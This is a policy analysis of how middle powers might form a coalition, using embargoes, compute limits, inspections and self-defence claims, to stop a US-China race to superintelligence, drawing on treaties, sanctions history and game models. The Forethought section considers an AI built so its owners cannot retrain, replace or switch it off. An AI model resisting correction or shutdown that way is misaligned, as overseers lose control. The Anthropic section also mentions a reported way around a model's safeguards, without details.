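| Targeted sanctions | One of its developers starts a forbidden training run |
| Broad embargo | Its AI systems take over most AI research |
| Full economic isolation | It continues towards superintelligence despite the embargo |

Besides isolating outsiders, members would claim a right of self-defence against the most dangerous projects, arguing that these threatened them as seriously as an armed attack.

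Members would agree on the red lines and penalties in advance and impose the penalties together. Suppose the United States crossed a red line and Japan alone stopped selling it chip materials. A German or South Korean company might take over some of the sales, and Washington could punish Japan alone. If thirty countries stopped on the same day, far fewer suppliers would be left to fill the gap, and Washington would have to spread its retaliation across all thirty. Fixed penalties would also let both great powers know beforehand what penalty each step would bring.

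The agreement needs a separate system for checking compliance, and Amadori and colleagues suggest Articles IV to IX of MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²² FLOP. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored data centre. Inspectors would check what the chips were doing, and governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers to detect forbidden research. Anyone who broke the limits without authorisation would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove intent.

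Both great powers would be in breach of these limits from the start. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, used about four times the permitted compute. Without a grace period, a coalition that adopted the limits would have to begin penalising both countries on its first day.

MIRI's system also assumes that the great powers would let inspectors in. Middle powers could inspect their own data centres, but most AI chips are elsewhere. Until the great powers joined, the coalition would have to judge their AI development from satellite images, electricity use, chip sales and intelligence. Several likely members get much of their intelligence from the United States, which would be very unlikely to help them build a case against its own developers.

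### Why the great powers might join

Amadori and colleagues reverse MIRI's order, in which the great powers agree first and bring in nearly everyone else. Their argument has three premises:

1. Each new member makes it costlier to stay outside the agreement.
2. If one great power joined, the other would be cut off from almost the whole world economy.
3. Each great power would rather join than face that isolation, so racing would give way to joining.

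The penalty for staying outside would probably grow as more states joined, but not evenly. If only Germany and Japan made a machine and Germany stopped selling it to outsiders, American buyers might pay a little more. If Japan then joined too, they could not buy the machine at all. Early members would therefore lose sales without having much effect on outsiders until the last supplier joined, when the effect could be large.

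Europe might still do some damage early. The Jacques Delors Institute's *Relearning the Language of Power* (2026) identifies 67 products for which the United States gets more than 80% of its imports from the EU, and 41 for which China does. They include insulin, ingredients for medicines and specialised machinery. But these are shares of imports, not of total consumption, and American factories also make insulin. A coalition that withheld insulin to stop a training run would also lose much public support.

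Even complete isolation might be bearable for the United States. Arnaud Costinot and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare (2018) estimate in *The US Gains from Trade* that ending all American trade would cost roughly 2% to 8% of GDP in the long run. The losses would be much larger in the first years, while factories looked for substitutes for imported parts. An embargo with gaps would cost less. After Western countries imposed extensive sanctions on Russia in 2022, China and India bought much of its oil, and Russia continued its war in Ukraine.

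The claim that one great power could isolate the other is stronger. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, which factories need to make magnets, and within months Washington agreed to lower some tariffs in return for renewed supplies. An embargo backed by China's whole economy would hurt the United States far more than anything middle powers could do alone. The United States could do similar damage to China by shutting it out of American markets and banks.

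Either the United States or China would have to go first and stop its own AI development while its rival continued. MIRI estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. The embargo would have to persuade China to pause within that time, and embargoes rarely work so fast. China is behind, so it would have less to lose by going first, but then America's closest allies would have to join China in enforcing an embargo against the United States.

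It's harder to test whether a great power would join rather than race, because no treaty has yet tried to stop a country from pursuing such a large prize. The closest evidence comes from two treaties that restrict trade with outsiders and an economic model of a third.

### Trade bans in the ozone and chemical weapons treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in fridges and spray cans. Members had to stop importing CFCs from outsiders in 1990 and exporting to them in 1993. They also restricted imports of products that contained CFCs. The threat to South Korea's exports of fridges and air-conditioned cars was probably an important reason it joined in 1992. By 2009 every UN member had joined.

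Members could exempt an outsider that already met the protocol's limits. An AI agreement could copy this rule. If the United States accepted inspections and training limits under its own law, the coalition could lift the penalties without asking the president to sign a treaty that middle powers had written.

The ozone treaty had advantages that an AI coalition would lack. The United States had pushed for it, and members already accounted for about four-fifths of world CFC consumption when it took effect in 1989. Chemical companies were developing substitutes to sell. From 1990 a fund paid developing countries' costs, which helped persuade China and India to join. The treaty's trade bans worked together with these payments, and most of the countries the bans threatened had little to gain from CFCs.

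The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better test because its trade measures put pressure on a great power. The treaty forbids members to send outsiders the most dangerous chemicals, and from 2000 it extended the ban to a second group that has some industrial uses. In early 1997 the US Senate had still not approved the treaty. American chemical companies warned that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved it on 24 April, five days before it took effect.

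The companies' losses were only part of the reason the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. It had helped negotiate the treaty, and if it had missed the deadline it would have had no say in the first decisions about inspections. It had also decided years earlier to destroy most of its chemical weapons, so it was giving up very little by joining.

Governments that valued chemical weapons for their security behaved differently. Egypt and North Korea never signed, and Israel signed but has not ratified. Syria joined only in 2013, after the United States threatened air strikes over a chemical attack near Damascus. Inspectors later found that Syria had kept using chemical weapons after joining. A government that expected superintelligence to decide its security would probably behave more like Syria than like the US Senate.

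### What climate clubs suggest about the size of the penalty

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus modelled a simpler penalty: a uniform tariff on all goods from countries outside a club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price. He divided the world into 15 regions and asked which would join. Without tariffs, only coalitions that required minimal emissions cuts held together. At a carbon price of $50 a tonne, a 5% tariff achieved over 90% of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10% tariff, the highest he tried, did not produce high participation.

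The more a state must give up to follow a rule, the larger the penalty for staying out has to be. The United States emits about 5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so a $100-per-tonne tax on all of it would raise around $500 billion, or 1.7% of GDP, and most of that money would stay in the country. A government that expected superintelligence to transform its economy and armed forces would expect to lose far more than that from a halt.

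Nordhaus also made the penalty easier to apply than it would be against a great power. A small tariff can benefit the countries that impose it, because foreign sellers often lower their prices to keep customers, whereas an embargo harms both sides immediately. He also proposed changing trade law to forbid outsiders from retaliating, which the United States and China would probably reject. Existing trade law limits discrimination between countries, although it makes an exception for emergencies in international relations.

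### When the target expects a decisive advantage

A country that won a race to superintelligence might gain power over the countries penalising it, whereas one that refuses to cut emissions only saves money. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, earlier work by the group behind the Amadori agreement, assumes that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. The leader could then end its isolation on its own terms, so it would weigh a few years of embargo against an advantage that might be permanent.

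China's fear of losing the race matters just as much. According to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, Chinese planners who believed the United States was about to build superintelligence would have to choose between permanent subordination and military action, perhaps limited strikes or cyberattacks on data centres. A state facing that choice would find it hard to stop its own project just because Europe had stopped buying its exports.

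Full isolation would also leave the coalition with little else to threaten. If it had already ended all trade with the United States, American leaders would lose no further exports to the coalition by continuing. The coalition could keep some influence by promising to lift the penalties as soon as a country admitted inspectors.

Amadori and colleagues accept that timing is critical. They think diplomatic and economic pressure could work if enough states joined early, but that even complete isolation might fail once a great power believed superintelligence was within reach. Their case therefore depends on the coalition growing strong while the great powers are still unsure what AI will bring, which is also when other governments have the least reason to accept the economic losses from an embargo.

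### When a pause serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026, considers whether a great power might stop without a penalty. It models two states that each choose to pause or race. A state that pauses develops AI as safely as possible, so it cannot cause a catastrophe, but it becomes less likely to win. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers.

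A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, where *W* measures how much winning matters. If either state loses control, both get −*C*. For example, *C* = 4 means a catastrophe is four times as bad as a safe win is good.

Take two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1), with little uncertainty about what building superintelligence requires (0.1 on the paper's scale). If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one races while the other pauses, the paper's formula gives the racer an 82% chance. With *C* = 4, a state's average results are:

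| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.50 | −0.31 |
| It races | 0.20 | −0.18 |

A state does better by pausing if its rival pauses (0.50 against 0.20), but by racing if its rival races, because the danger is then already there and the state may as well try to win. The paper calls this situation, in which both states would prefer a joint pause, "Trust". It fits the argument in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) that a race to superintelligence is mainly a problem of trust and that each side would stop if it could be sure the other would too.

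With these settings, Trust covers values of *C* between about 1.59 and 8.86. Below 1.59, both states race even if each expects the other to pause. Above 8.86, both pause whatever the other does. When one state is well ahead, it may pause because it expects to win anyway, while the weaker state races for a chance to overtake it.

Doubling the uncertainty about what superintelligence requires lowers the two thresholds to about 0.76 and 2.16, because racing then adds less to a state's chance of winning. Making victory less valuable also lowers them. A coalition might therefore help by persuading both governments that the loser would remain secure, though middle powers could hardly guarantee that security.

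The paper doesn't model penalties from other countries, but its payoffs can be used to estimate how large they would have to be. In the example, a state that expects its rival to race gets 0.13 more by racing than by pausing. A penalty for racing worth more than 0.13 would therefore make pausing the better choice whatever the rival did. With *C* = 1, the penalty would have to exceed 0.21.

If complete isolation cost the United States 8% of GDP a year, and its leaders valued winning at 50% of GDP a year, the penalty would equal 0.16 of the value of winning. That would be enough in the first case but not in the second. If they valued winning at 100% of GDP a year, the penalty would equal only 0.08, too little in either case. These comparisons favor the coalition because they assume that isolation would last as long as the benefits of winning.

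The joint pause in the model also differs from the halt that MIRI and Amadori want. In the model, one state still wins safely after the pause, so each keeps a 50% chance of supremacy. A halt that might last decades would offer neither state that chance. It could appeal more to the state that was behind, since it would take away the leader's expected victory.

Governments act on the danger they perceive. The paper argues that perceived danger is rising and points to polls, open letters and government measures since 2023. One of those measures is President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a ban on superintelligence. Both points are reasons to be cautious about the claim that leaders are becoming more willing to pause, though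 neither affects the mathematics.

### How long governments can wait

Leaders may change their minds only after a serious accident, and Barnett asks whether they would still be able to stop AI development by then. *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, lists 15 developments that could make stopping much harder or impossible, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
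|---|---|---|
| Better training methods | Existing chips that nobody can track | Tampering with chip monitoring |
| New kinds of AI that need less compute | New chip production that nobody can track | Lobbying by AI companies |
| Training a catastrophically dangerous model | Training spread across many small sites | States refusing inspection |
| Releasing such a model | Failed limits on research | Weak deterrence and enforcement |
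| Releasing AI that can run without human help | Society's dependence on AI | |
| | War or a wider spread of power between states | |

A great power that refuses inspectors can admit them later, but it may not be able to undo a model it trains in the meantime. Developers make many copies of a model during training, and the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Nobody has a reliable way to prove to another government that every copy is gone. Because a few chips can run a finished model, governments would have to monitor small computers as well as the largest data centres.

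Barnett wants governments to prepare for restraint now, even if they never use it. He recommends tracking AI chips, requiring new ones to report their location, and selling small buyers access to cloud computing instead of chips. He also wants developers to report what their models can do. Middle powers could do much of this at home, and those that supply chips could help track production. These steps would cost far less than an embargo and wouldn't require any great power to sign an agreement.

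Penalties could make future inspections harder. Barnett wants the chip supply chain to stay concentrated because inspectors can watch a few factories more easily than many. If an embargo led the United States or China to build its own complete supply chain, inspectors would have more factories to find. Barnett also expects restraint to become harder as more countries develop advanced AI, which is a problem for middle powers that want to build their own.

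The paper gives no date after which restraint will be impossible. Barnett thinks nobody can know in advance which model will be too dangerous or how many untracked chips are too many, so he advises acting early. A government that doubts AI will soon be catastrophic could accept his whole list and still see no need to hurry. But the cheap measures would still be useful if that government turned out to be wrong, whereas an embargo imposed too early would do a lot of damage for nothing.

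### Whether self-defence could justify an attack

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other unless the Security Council authorises it or they act in self-defence. The United States and China can each veto the Council's decisions, so a coalition could not get authorisation against either of them. It would have to rely on Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

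Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may also act just before an attack. They often cite a standard from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, in which British forces destroyed an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. US secretary of state Daniel Webster later wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A training run that might produce a dangerous system in a year falls far short of that standard, and the developer might not intend to harm anyone.

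Supporters can reply that this standard makes no sense for superintelligence, because defence might be impossible once an attack began. Some lawyers read "imminent" to mean the last opportunity to prevent an attack, but they generally have in mind an enemy that has already decided to attack. If the possibility of an accident were enough, any state could justify bombing a neighbour's laboratory by claiming that its research might go wrong.

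The Security Council has judged one fairly similar case. In 1981 Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor and claimed self-defence because it believed Iraq would use the reactor to make weapons. The Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. When Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, the Council condemned neither country. Powerful states can escape the consequences of a weak legal argument, but a coalition of middle powers that attacked a powerful state probably could not.

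Because AI companies are private, the coalition might try another argument, the controversial doctrine that a state may use force against a private group in another country if that country is unwilling or unable to deal with it. *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (Terranova, 2023) examines this doctrine, which applies only after the group has carried out an armed attack. The doctrine might cover a company whose AI had already killed people on a large scale, but not one that was only training a model.

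MIRI's related draft, *Article XII*, makes a similar claim to Amadori's in more detail. Published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it would allow a state to launch cyberattacks, seize chips and carry out military strikes if it had credible evidence that someone was developing superintelligence. Except in emergencies, the state would first have to try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. It would have to limit harm to civilians, state its aims publicly and stop once the threat had passed. Other members would promise not to retaliate or treat the action as aggression.

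These safeguards would make an attack less reckless, but it would still be unlawful. A treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that has not agreed to it, so a dozen middle powers could not remove America's protection under the UN Charter. The Charter also overrides any other treaty that conflicts with it. Members might be able to agree in advance to action on their own territory, though that would be legally doubtful if a member later withdrew its consent.

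Few middle powers could carry out such an attack, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. The best-known argument for sabotaging superintelligence projects concerns great powers. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's prediction that countries would use cyberattacks or even strikes on power plants to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence. China could threaten the United States in this way because it could survive the resulting conflict, at least for a time, whereas the same threat from Canada or Spain would not be credible.

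*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, also from AI Frontiers, defends such threats as self-defence. It responds to Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, who call the threats "unilateral and coercive". It accepts that building superintelligence is not yet widely seen as a grave provocation, but predicts that norms will change. A coalition could try to change those norms sooner by declaring superintelligence projects a threat to every state. It need not claim a right to bomb anyone, a claim that would probably drive away the cautious governments it needs as members.

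### Where Washington and Beijing stood in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, the two great powers were discussing AI measures much lighter than a halt. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents. But Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

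US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans on 10 November, shortly before Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen. He expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping people in control of them, but warned against illusions about their differences. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, he had told CNBC in May that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

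Many middle powers have also asked for testing and incident reports, so a coalition that limited itself to these might find some agreement in Washington and Beijing. Neither government has shown similar interest in limiting how powerful its models become. In early December, Congress was still moving towards tighter controls on chip equipment for China, and Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami that month.

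Both governments have also become less willing to endorse texts that middle powers initiate. At REAIM, a series of summits on military AI, the United States and China both endorsed the first summit's statement in 2023. Only the United States endorsed the 2024 statement, and neither had endorsed the third by late February 2026. By then, the number of supporting states had fallen from more than 60 in 2024 to 40 (RSIS, 2026). These statements were not binding and carried no penalties for staying out.

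## Retaliation, defection and the choice to side with one great power

A great power can target one member of a coalition instead of confronting the whole group at once. It can threaten something that member values more than the agreement, and promise to drop the threat if the member leaves.

Suppose twenty states sign an AI agreement that is worth $4 billion a year to each of them, and the United States threatens one of them with tariffs that would cost it $10 billion a year. That state would be $6 billion a year better off leaving. If it leaves, the United States never has to impose the tariffs, and so loses almost nothing by threatening them. The next member is then easier to persuade because an agreement among nineteen states is worth less, especially if the state that left was the only supplier of something.

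The other nineteen could keep the first state in the coalition by paying it $6 billion a year, or about $316 million each. If the United States threatened all twenty, their losses would reach $200 billion and no member would be left to compensate the others, though the United States would also have to disrupt its own trade with all of them. Sharing losses is therefore mainly a defence against a great power that targets members one at a time.

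A conditional agreement is probably most vulnerable just before it takes effect. Its members don't yet have any benefits to lose, and a great power only has to win over one state whose signature the agreement needs. Under the 20% thresholds that Amadori and colleagues proposed, that state would probably be India.

The United States took similar action in 2025 against a planned charge on greenhouse gas emissions from ships. In April, members of the International Maritime Organization backed the plan by 63 votes to 16. Before the final vote in October, the United States threatened countries that supported the plan with port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions on officials. Members then voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. Greece and Cyprus, which have large shipping industries, abstained instead of voting with the rest of the EU.

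### What a great power can threaten

*Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* lists what the United States might do if middle powers tried to build their own frontier AI company. It could impose tariffs, stop sharing intelligence, block exports of Nvidia chips or restrict access to American coding agents. The United States could use the same measures against a restraint coalition, and most have precedents. China has its own means of pressure, mainly its market and its factories.

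| Means | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks and threatened new tariffs over Canada's tax on digital services | Canada dropped the tax two days later |
| Security support | In March 2025 the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it | It resumed both after Ukraine accepted a ceasefire proposal |
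| Cloud services | In 2025 the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost his Microsoft email after US sanctions | The court chose European software to replace Microsoft's |
| Chips | From 2023 American officials pressed the Emirati AI company G42 over its links to China | G42 cut those links and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it |
| Access to a market | In 2021 China blocked Lithuanian goods after Taiwan opened an office in Vilnius under its own name | Lithuania kept the office |
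| AI models | In June 2026 the United States barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models | It made no demand of other governments |

Microsoft says it never stopped serving the court as a whole.

Chip rules can also divide a coalition without any threat. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a framework that sorted countries into three tiers for chip exports. It put ten EU members in the top tier and the other seventeen in the second. Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* points out that this endangered any joint European project that included countries from both tiers. Leicht thought the affected governments hardly reacted, although Poland and the European Commission did object publicly. The Trump administration withdrew the framework that May, before companies had to comply.

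A great power can also offer a state benefits beyond relief from retaliation. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes exclusive deals that give a middle power access to AI in return for its natural resources or manufacturing capacity. A coalition that plans only for retaliation could still lose members to such deals.

### How China answered the Dutch over Nexperia

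Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, makes diodes, transistors and other simple parts that carmakers use in large numbers. It belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech, which the United States put on a trade blacklist in December 2024. According to Dutch court documents, American officials told the Dutch government in June 2025 that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive would probably have to leave if the company wanted an exemption. On 29 September the United States extended the blacklist to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted one.

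The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law to give himself the power to block Nexperia's decisions. He said he feared that the chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe, and denied acting under American pressure. An Amsterdam court then suspended the chief executive. On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged about 70% of the chips the company made in Europe. Before the end of the month, Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico for lack of chips, and Volkswagen warned that it might have to do the same.

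The United States and China did much to settle the dispute themselves. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October. The United States then suspended its new ownership rule for a year, and China began to allow exports for civilian use. On 19 November, seven weeks after issuing his order, Karremans suspended it, calling the move a show of goodwill, but the court left the chief executive suspended.

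Most of the damage fell outside the Netherlands, on carmakers that had no part in the decision. China could turn members of an AI coalition against each other in the same way. If the Netherlands withheld chip equipment and China responded by stopping parts for German cars, the German government would have good reason to press the Dutch to back down. But the Dutch government acted alone and with very little preparation. A coalition could stockpile critical parts beforehand and agree on who would get them first.

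### The order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, whether they were abroad or in the United States. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. It arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company switched both models off for all customers, including Americans, and left its other models running. The government has never published the order, but a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

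Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the method had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies a 2018 export control law as the most likely legal basis for the directive. The Commerce Department often uses that law to send companies private letters about chip exports to China, but it had never sent one this broad.

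The government restored Americans' access first. In late June it let Anthropic offer Mythos to more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it no longer needed a licence for either model, as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic said it would let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release. Winter-Levy and colleagues note that the government had also temporarily stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public.

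The order showed that the US government can cut off foreign users within hours and without a vote in Congress, though it wasn't coercion of other states, since Washington asked nothing of them. Anthropic mentions no exception for allies, not even for Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. The order also hurt the United States because American customers lost the models too. If developers learn to check nationality reliably, the government could cut off only the members of a coalition, with much less harm at home.

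### Immunity agreements after the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences, began work in July 2002 without the United States. Washington feared that the court would prosecute American soldiers, so it asked governments one by one to promise not to hand Americans over. A law passed that August cut military aid to members of the court that refused, but exempted NATO members and other important allies, including Japan, South Korea and Australia. In July 2003 the United States suspended military aid to 35 countries, and from late 2004 Congress put some economic aid at risk too.

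About 100 governments had signed by the end of 2006, nearly half of them members of the court. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court, a network of campaign groups, counted 54 that had publicly refused. They included Canada and every EU member, which had little aid to lose, but also Kenya, Mali and Niger, which lost some. The political scientist Judith Kelley found in *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?* (2007) that states were more likely to refuse if they valued the court and had a strong rule of law at home.

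The policy also hurt the United States. American commanders complained that they were losing contact with Latin American armed forces while China offered those forces training. In 2006 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice compared the aid cuts to shooting oneself in the foot. President Bush began waiving the cuts that year, and Congress repealed the cuts to military aid in 2008.

No member left the court over the pressure, but a government could keep both its aid and its membership by signing the immunity agreement. Washington could offer AI coalition members a similar compromise, such as staying in the coalition but exempting American companies from its limits. If the Netherlands or South Korea accepted, the AI agreement would lose most of its effect even if no member left. Its text should therefore forbid such side agreements.

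The court is a hopeful precedent in one respect, because the United States did not want to punish the allies it needed most, and many members of an AI coalition would be those same allies. But Washington saw the court as a risk to some of its soldiers. It might punish even close allies over AI if it thought the technology would decide its future power.

### Sharing losses and penalising departures

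The political scientist Ian Bremmer argues in *This moment in history & role of middle powers* (Hindustan Times) that middle powers should promise a joint response to tariffs against any one of them, much as NATO members promise to defend each other. NATO's promise has depended heavily on American military power, and no middle power has comparable economic weight. Each member would also prefer that the others retaliate.

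The EU has gone furthest in turning the idea into law. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to change a policy of the EU or one of its members. The Commission has up to four months to investigate, and the member states then normally have eight weeks to decide whether coercion has taken place. A finding of coercion needs the support of 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so no single government can block it. If talks fail, the Commission can impose tariffs, exclude foreign companies from public contracts, and restrict their services, investments or intellectual property.

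Under its anti-coercion instrument, the EU would take about six months just to confirm that coercion took place, whereas China's ban on Nexperia's exports stopped a car factory in less than four weeks. The instrument is more useful as a deterrent. The EU had not yet used it in January 2026, when Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs over Greenland. President Macron of France called for its use, and Trump dropped the threat within days. But share prices had fallen sharply and NATO's secretary-general had negotiated with Trump, so it is hard to tell how much the instrument mattered. It doesn't cover the withdrawal of troops or intelligence, and it protects only EU members, so Britain, Canada, Norway and Singapore would need something else.

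Compensation has worked on a small scale. After China blocked Lithuania's goods, the European Commission approved €130 million in Lithuanian state support for the affected companies, and Taiwan offered a $200 million investment fund and $1 billion in credit. But China had been buying only about 1% of Lithuania's exports. No coalition fund could replace the Chinese or American market for South Korea, which sold about $130 billion of goods to China in 2024 and almost as much to the United States.

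After Amadori and colleagues published their proposal in 2025, a critic objected online that it assumed members would bear retaliation together, when the United States could instead press each one separately and make it attractive to leave early. One author agreed that this was a good point and said they had not had time to address it in the first version. The author suggested very heavy penalties for leaving, but thought the agreement would ultimately depend on governments being deeply convinced of the danger. A government would be hard to tempt away if it believed that even the best outcome of a race would be the end of its own state.

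In the twenty-state example, a penalty of more than $6 billion a year would stop the threatened member from leaving. But that member would then lose at least $10 billion whether it left or stayed, and a government that foresaw this might never sign. The penalty would also fall on the state that had already suffered most. A one-year notice period, like the Kyoto Protocol's, seems better because a great power would have to keep up its tariffs for that long, although the member might stop complying in the meantime. Kelley's findings offer some support for the author's point about conviction.

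### Siding with a great power

A middle power could avoid most of this pressure by allying itself with one great power. It would then hope that its patron wins the race to superintelligence, a strategy the group behind the Amadori agreement calls the "Vassal's Wager". The group rejects this strategy because too much has to go right: the patron has to win the race, keep control of what it builds and avoid a devastating war with its rival. Even then, the smaller state would have no defence if its patron later decided to ignore its sovereignty.

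A middle power might give its patron a 60% chance of winning the race, an 85% chance of keeping control if it wins, and a 90% chance of avoiding war. Siding with the patron would then succeed about 46% of the time. If the state values life under a patron half as much as being safe and independent, siding with the patron is worth about 23% of the best outcome. A coalition with more than a 23% chance of stopping the race would be the better choice, even if failure left the state with nothing.

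All these numbers are guesses, but they show where the group's argument is weakest. A state that refuses to take sides is still exposed to a war or an uncontrolled AI if the race continues, so these dangers count against the wager only if the coalition has a real chance of preventing them. Someone who thinks that chance is 5% could accept everything the group says about vassals and still choose to become a vassal.

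States can also negotiate the terms of their alignment with a great power. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) presents the United Arab Emirates as the model. The UAE used its money, energy and location to get American data centres and advanced models, and gave up on full technological independence. Chatham House calls alignment a bet that the patron will stay willing and able to provide access, and recommends written guarantees and a way out. The June order is a reason to doubt that a developer's guarantee would be worth much without one from the US government.

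### Forethought's bargain with the United States

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has developed a tougher version of siding with the United States. It thinks American companies will probably build superintelligence and that the United States needs its allies' help to stay ahead of China. It argues that middle powers should provide that help in return for continued access to frontier AI and new military technology.

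Access to AI models might be enough to keep middle powers prosperous. A model creates value only when combined with factories, workers, expertise and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If several developers compete on price, much of the gain could go to the model's users instead of its makers. To secure access, middle powers could host data centres, invest in AI companies and use their models so widely that cutting these countries off would be expensive.

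Middle powers would also need an alternative to the United States. Forethought thinks China is the only credible one, and that middle powers should therefore be ready to sell it chips and chipmaking equipment if Washington refuses them access. Forethought admits that this is far outside mainstream politics. The plan would also be hard to carry out, partly because US law can stop ASML from shipping machines to China. Later, allies might demand the ability to destroy American data centres if the United States broke the deal.

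If that failed, they would insist that American superintelligence be designed to refuse any order to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. Forethought acknowledges that this promise would be reliable only if the United States could not retrain the system, replace it or switch it off, which would mean permanently handing political and military power to an AI. Other countries would find it very hard to verify that the United States had given up this control.

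Forethought wants middle powers to demand a pause if the United States is heading for total dominance. It expects the United States to refuse if the risk of AI acting against its designers' intentions looks low, and it thinks any pause would be temporary. But the bargain it proposes could make a pause less likely. Allies that supply chips in return for access help the United States go faster, and a threat to supply China gives both countries another reason to hurry.

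### The Carnegie authors' four scenarios

Winter-Levy and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace think the right strategy depends on how fast frontier AI improves and on the size of the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and cheap or open alternatives. Nobody yet knows either. Combining fast or slow progress with a large or small gap gives four scenarios, which they call Chokepoint World, Transform or Die, Tiered Access, and Adopt for Advantage.

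In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. American developers learn to stop competitors from copying their models, and export controls keep China short of chips. The US government then has the means and the motive to keep the best systems from foreigners. Allied governments may lobby for special access while ordinary users get weaker models. The paper treats the June restrictions as an early sign of this world. It advises some middle powers to find a place in the supply chain, or another form of mutual dependence, that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off.

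Losing access to American models would matter much less if open models were only slightly behind. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that open models trail proprietary ones by five to twelve months. If that held, a country that lost American models could switch to open ones and fall at most a year behind. A year's delay might mean slightly worse office software if AI progress is slow, or hospitals with no defence against new cyberattacks if it is fast. But a small gap would also make restraint harder, because the coalition would have to monitor many more developers close to the frontier.

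### Hedging in Singapore, South Korea and India

Some states would prefer to work with both great powers and postpone choosing between them. Tran describes Singapore, South Korea and India as "technological swing states" that delay commitments, align with one side only on some issues, and offer to mediate on rules and standards. Tran thinks AI gives them an unusual opportunity. Even developers can't fully explain how their models work, so governments have to rely on audits and certificates, which a country that both sides trust could provide.

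Singapore comes closest to this. It belongs to the American-led Pax Silica, but in 2025 its national AI programme based a new model for South-East Asian languages on one from China's Alibaba. The same year, Singapore brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on priorities for AI safety research.

South Korea has less freedom because Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory chip factories in China that need American equipment. In August 2025 the United States withdrew the companies' standing permission to import this equipment, and later replaced it with annual approvals.

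India's size did not protect it either. In August 2025 Trump raised tariffs on Indian goods to 50%, half of which was a penalty for buying Russian oil. China bought more Russian oil but did not face the same penalty. In February 2026 Trump cut the tariff to 18% and said that India had agreed to stop the purchases. India joined Pax Silica the same month.

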